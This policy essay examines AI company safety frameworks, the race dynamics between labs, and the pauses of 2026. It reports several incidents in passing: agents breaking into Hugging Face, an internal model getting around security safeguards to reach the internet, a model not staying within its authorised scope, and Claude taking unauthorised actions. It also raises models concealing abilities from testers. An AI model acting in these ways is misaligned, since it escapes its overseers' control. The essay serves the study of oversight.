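The Code requires a company that signs it to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but the company may express the estimate in words such as "unlikely" instead of numbers. It must also set *risk acceptance criteria* in advance. These are normally measurable tiers defined by what a model can do, though the company may add risk estimates. A company can therefore decide whether a risk is acceptable without a numerical probability.

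When the company compares a model with its tiers, it must leave a safety margin to allow for abilities the tests missed, improvements after the tests, and safeguards that people get around. In the earlier example, a score of 67 percent against a threshold of 70 should therefore count as a warning. The Code doesn't specify the size of the margin, so the company chooses it and has to justify it to the EU's AI Office. The company may proceed only if it finds both the individual risks and the overall risk acceptable.

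OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that fall under the AI Act. The company also continues to use its Preparedness Framework, and says the two may define catastrophic risk differently. A model could therefore fall below a threshold in one framework but still require action under the other.

### Whether the missing numbers hide confidence

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reviews the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. It criticises the companies because none had a process for estimating probabilities or stated how much risk it would accept after applying its safeguards. MIRI believes that building superintelligence would probably lead to disaster.

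They argue that a company that continues anyway implicitly claims that every danger missing from its framework is small enough to ignore. Wording can hide such a claim. They would change Google DeepMind's reference to models that "pose risks of severe harm" to models that "we assess to pose risks of severe harm", because a test can miss a dangerous ability. They want each company to publish its estimate of the total risk, the reliability of its safeguards, the error rates of its tests, and the risk it is willing to accept, so that people will dispute these numbers.

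OpenAI's 2025 framework answers part of the criticism of its 2023 version. It treats test results as a lower bound on a model's abilities and requires staff to assess the risk that remains after safeguards, but it still doesn't define "sufficiently" numerically.

The best reply is that a published number may not help anyone decide. In the earlier five-step example, a company could publish a total near the bottom of a very wide range and defend each part of the calculation. A company also doesn't have to claim to know the risk to follow a fixed rule. For example, OpenAI can keep its training computers offline without knowing how likely a model is to misuse an internet connection.

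This is a good defence of the internet ban and the waiting period, but a poor one of "sufficiently minimize". A company that releases a High model has decided that the remaining risk is low enough, so it has at least a rough upper limit in mind. Outsiders can reasonably ask what that limit is and how the company arrived at it, even if the answer is a wide range. The same question applies to Amodei's claim that the right choices can make AI's risks "very small".

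Companies could also measure some of what Collman and colleagues ask for without having to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. A developer could train several models to conceal a known ability, give them to its testers, and count how often the testers fail to find it. The result would help outsiders judge how far to trust a score below the threshold, although it would not cover every way a model might hide an ability.

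## Have the commitments held when they were costly?

AI developers made several costly safety decisions in 2026, but published rules required few of them. Executives made most of them as situations arose, often after something had gone wrong. Anthropic removed a rule that could have forced it to stop training.

### Thirty yes-or-no questions

The broadest evidence concerns eight voluntary commitments that 16 companies made to the White House, 15 of them in 2023 and Apple in 2024. The commitments included having testers attack their models, protecting unreleased weights and reporting their models' limitations. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched each company's public documents up to the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored each company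 on every indicator. They agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their co-authors.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, Anthropic had 80 and Apple had 13. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The results section gives this average as 22.9 percent, which is impossible if, as it also states, 11 companies scored zero and none met all three indicators.)

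A low score may only mean that a company published little, because missing evidence counts as zero, and some companies have good reason to keep security details secret. A high score can also mean little, because companies that made no audio or images could get full marks for labelling AI-generated ones. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to sell the models. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether companies had changed their behaviour because of the commitments.

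None of the eight commitments specifies when a company must hold a model back. The scores are therefore useful evidence about disclosure but provide little evidence about what companies do when they could lose a lead by prioritizing safety.

### A pledge to pause

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic pledged not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards for them. Keeping that pledge could have put the company at a serious disadvantage. Anthropic removed the pledge in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

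Anthropic's reason was a collective-action problem, in which each company does worse by acting alone although all would gain by acting together. gu-log's *Anthropic Tears Up Its Own Safety Promise* (2026) quotes the argument that if careful companies stopped and others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Some safeguards were also more than any one company could provide. The original plan envisaged security strong enough to stop governments from stealing model weights, but RAND had found this "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Under the old pledge, Anthropic might have had to stop because it could not provide that security.

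Both reasons have some merit, but Anthropic could have foreseen in 2023 that it would face competition, and a pledge to pause matters most when rivals are close. Removing the pledge under competitive pressure looks much like the time inconsistency described earlier, even if Anthropic sincerely believed that a pause would make everyone less safe.

Anthropic now separates the measures it will take alone from those it thinks the whole industry should take. It also promises to publish Risk Reports on the dangers of its models, the evidence and the safeguards. It says it will work towards outside review of these reports. The safeguards it already applied to its models stay in place. But Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

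Chris Painter of METR worried that danger could now grow gradually, without any single moment that caused alarm. If each new model is 20 percent more dangerous than the last and the company accepts each increase, then after ten increases the danger is about six times as great, although nobody ever decided to accept a sixfold increase. A Risk Report could reveal this by comparing each model with a fixed starting point, but the company would still have to decide whether to stop.

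### The pauses of 2026

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI halted some research and checked each workload before letting it resume. In August it paused part of its training for two weeks. mtslive, in *OpenAI Paces the Frontier*, calls this the first time in the company's ten-year history that it had paused training over safety. Its earlier delays, such as seven months of tests before GPT-4, had held up releases rather than training.

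OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was part of the reason for the August pause, because the company's Astra model might already have reached the framework's Critical level in cybersecurity. But OpenAI itself decided which training to stop and for how long. OpenAI lost two weeks of work on its latest models because of the pause.

In September an internal OpenAI model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models, Business Standard reports. It did so in response to the incident, not because a model had crossed a capability threshold. OpenAI said the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, but outsiders cannot easily measure how much.

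OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This problem falls outside the three areas where the framework sets capability thresholds, so the decision again seems to have been discretionary. OpenAI gave up whatever it would have earned from an October release.

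Anthropic's models also took unauthorised actions during security tests, and the company paused some of its training environments while it improved monitoring and containment. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that product teams stopped developing new features. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic blamed the incidents partly on its own operational security. No public threshold had required these pauses. A company can still decide in advance what will end a discretionary pause, as Anthropic did by requiring each reassigned team to meet certain security criteria before finishing.

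On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had delayed *pre-training*, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. No incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the explanation that Anthropic had "recently decided" to require better alignment and security than it had at the time. The company will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January.

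This too was discretionary, because Anthropic had only just chosen the standard and will judge its own compliance. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presents the company's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. The revised scaling policy would probably not have required the delay, since Amodei says US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, which is hardly a significant lead.

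The same closeness means that a six-week delay could use up much of Anthropic's lead, or half of it if the nearest rival is three months behind. However, Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, so investors do not seem to have expected a serious loss. Anthropic also used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, Global News reports. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished one round of pre-training and would have moved its computers to later stages of training anyway. Outsiders would need to see Anthropic's earlier plans to answer that.

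Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the summer's slowdowns were a good first step but the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. A rival cannot plan around a pause it learns about afterwards and that may never happen again.

### Two developers and a shared risk

Suppose companies A and B must each decide whether to slow down for safety or race. If both slow down, each gets 60 units. A company that races takes 30 units of business from its rival. It also adds a risk of catastrophe, a loss of 40 units that the two companies share equally. These figures are invented.

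| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | A 60, B 60 | A 10, B 70 |
| A races | A 70, B 10 | A 20, B 20 |

Whatever B does, A gets 10 units more by racing, and the same is true of B. So both race and get 20 each, although both would prefer to slow down together. Even if they promised each other to slow down, each would still gain 10 by breaking the promise.

Racing is tempting because it wins business from the other company and because that company bears part of the danger. In this example, removing either reason would end the temptation. If racing won no business, A would lose 20 units and gain nothing. If A had to bear all the risk it added, it would lose 40 units to gain 30.

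*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) builds a larger model on the same two forces, keeping the earlier assumptions of 18 months of development at full speed and a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Each company chooses what share of its compute to spend on capability research. A lower share delays its most advanced AI model but leaves more time for safety knowledge to accumulate.

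Let *V* be the value of a month, meaning how much the total hazard over the period would fall if every company took one month longer. Suppose there are *N* similar companies and one of them considers a month's delay:

1. The delay reduces the total hazard by only *V*/*N*, because the other companies carry on as before.
2. The company loses *r*, the monthly discount for being paid later. It also loses κ(*N* − 1)π/*N* because its odds of winning the market get worse. Here κ measures how much a month's lead improves the odds, and π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner.
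3. The company accepts the delay only if the benefit is at least as large as the loss. Multiplying both by *N* gives

*V* ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

With three companies, *r* at 0.25 percent, κ at 7.5 percent and π at one half, the right-hand side is about 8.3 percent a month. A common rule delays all the companies together and leaves their odds unchanged, so it is worth accepting when *V* is only 0.25 percent. If all three slowed to the pace that is best for them as a group, each would therefore gain by speeding up again, and Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold.

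| Who slows down | Compute spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% | 75% |
| One company | 0.06% (the other two: 35%) | 57% |
| All three, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 47% |
| All three, with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 6% |

Restraint by one company lowers the risk by 18 percentage points, about a quarter of the reduction under the unlimited common rule. But by Gan's formula for the odds, that company's chance of winning the market would fall from a third to about 1 percent. The unlimited rule is hardly a practical alternative, since development would take 69 months.

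The model does not prove that real companies are caught in such a race, because Gan assumed that they spend half their compute on capability research and chose κ to produce that result. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75 percent, the figure a racing company requires falls from 33 times the common rule's figure to about 7 times. If the chance is below about 12 percent, no value of κ produces the assumed race.

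Each company in the model also chooses its research share only once, so it cannot promise to slow down only while its rivals do. In the two-company example, suppose A and B make such a promise and face the same choice many times. If A cheats and B sees it, A gains 10 units once and then gets 20 instead of 60 in every later round. The promise could hold under these conditions, but it would fail if B could not see what A was doing, or if A expected a single round to decide the race.

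### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, a team that makes sure the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees the results. The Accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not limit the speed of development. Companies do not have to publish their audit results.

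Gan finds that the Accord would not slow the race, because each company would gain as much as before from speeding up. Audits could still make development safer. In the two-company example, suppose audits halve the danger that racing adds, from 40 units to 20. If both companies race, each now gets 40 units instead of 20. But each company's gain from racing also rises, from 10 units to 20, because it takes on only 10 units of risk to win 30 units of business.

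The larger model shows the same side effect. If every company had to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety instead of 5, the companies would raise the share spent on capability research from 50 to 75 percent. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent if a common rule also set the pace. This supports adding a limit on speed to the Accord, but it is a poor reason to oppose audits, since the risk still falls considerably. Gan's model does not measure how well the audits would work.

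### Evaluators inside the company

An outside evaluator can make a conditional pledge possible by showing each company what the other is doing. In September Amodei proposed *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's, and Anthropic committed to having them regardless of what other companies did. METR has since reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. An evaluator with such access could check whether the six-week delay changed Anthropic's plans.

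However, thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the promise has been only partly kept. AI companies have let evaluators in but have not given them everything an employee could see, partly to protect intellectual property. In the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, Conrad Stosz, who used to run the US government's AI testing centre, questions whether evaluators can keep their independence and credibility. He also objects that companies choose their own evaluators and decide what they assess. Stosz now works for an evaluation company, but his objection is sound, because an evaluator that can lose access over an unwelcome report has a reason to be lenient.

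Even an independent evaluator doesn't change the payoffs alone. Detection has to cost the company something, such as customers, staff or a fine.

### Common rules and legal force

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for common rules, so that a company that takes more time for safety does not fall behind. But companies that agree to slow down together may break competition law, so Anthropic has called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism". Gan notes that US officials judge some joint standards by weighing their effects. Gan also suggests treating safety standards differently from agreements on prices or output. A common rule also leaves each company with the same incentive to cheat in secret.

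Gan points out that publishing every research finding immediately would remove both sources of the race without limiting speed. No company could get ahead, and all would share the same progress and danger. In practice, though, companies publish late and incompletely, and publication would also help foreign rivals.

A legal penalty directly reduces the incentive to cheat. In the two-company example, a fine of more than 10 units is enough to stop both companies from racing if violators are certain to be fined. If inspectors catch only one violation in four, the fine has to exceed 40. A legislature can therefore set smaller penalties when evaluators are good at catching violations, and their findings matter more when a penalty can follow.

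Safety commitments already have some legal force. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act has a similar requirement, and the EU's Code of Practice asks companies that sign it to set one up.

These laws make it riskier for a company to ignore its own safety rules, but the company still writes much of those rules itself. SB 53 had been in force for nearly two months when Anthropic removed its pledge to pause. Anthropic had also written a framework for SB 53 separate from its scaling policy, and thezvi worries that companies will write one document for the law and another that they actually use. Neither state law limits how fast models may improve.

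*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI and concludes that voluntary commitments govern the most capable systems in practice, although they have the weakest institutional design of the six. The comparison relies on one researcher's ratings, but Amodei also rejects self-regulation as a complete solution, arguing that a single non-compliant company could endanger the public.

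US legislation has largely stalled. It may become easier to pass when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, although the White House may resist, according to Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

### Who gains from restraint

Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research company PitchBook, told the Los Angeles Times that calls for caution help the leading companies win over investors before going public. He also thinks those companies are building a "moat" by presenting themselves as the safest choice for investors and suppliers. Others say the warnings distract from present problems. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, points to the military use of AI, which already kills people. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI employee, fears that so much talk uses up the political will to act.

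The rise in Anthropic's share price fits Rolfes's view that caution can be good publicity. But a company can profit from a delay that also makes its model safer. In the two-company example, if slowing down earned a company more than 10 units of goodwill, it would no longer want to race. Amodei relies on this effect, which he calls a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in that practice.

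This is his account of his own company's influence. Even if he is right, a company gets publicity for announcing a commitment whether or not it keeps it, so this incentive also depends on someone checking that it does.

Laws can also protect large companies, which can more easily afford audits and lawyers. Amodei's proposed law would reduce this problem by covering only frontier companies. It would do less to reduce the advantage Rolfes describes, which comes from reputation and deals with suppliers.

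The objection that restraint lets a worse developer take the lead is harder to answer. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post imagines a company that sees an 80 percent chance of a good outcome if it develops advanced AI first and a 60 percent chance if a rival does. By its own estimates, stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely. The figures are illustrative, and they leave out that rivals might slow down in response, as they do in Gan's example when one company almost stops. In other versions of the model, rivals respond to milder restraint by speeding up.

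Two companies can each make this argument about the other, as with the careless rival described earlier. At least one of them is wrong that it is safer, but under a common rule they would not have to agree on which.
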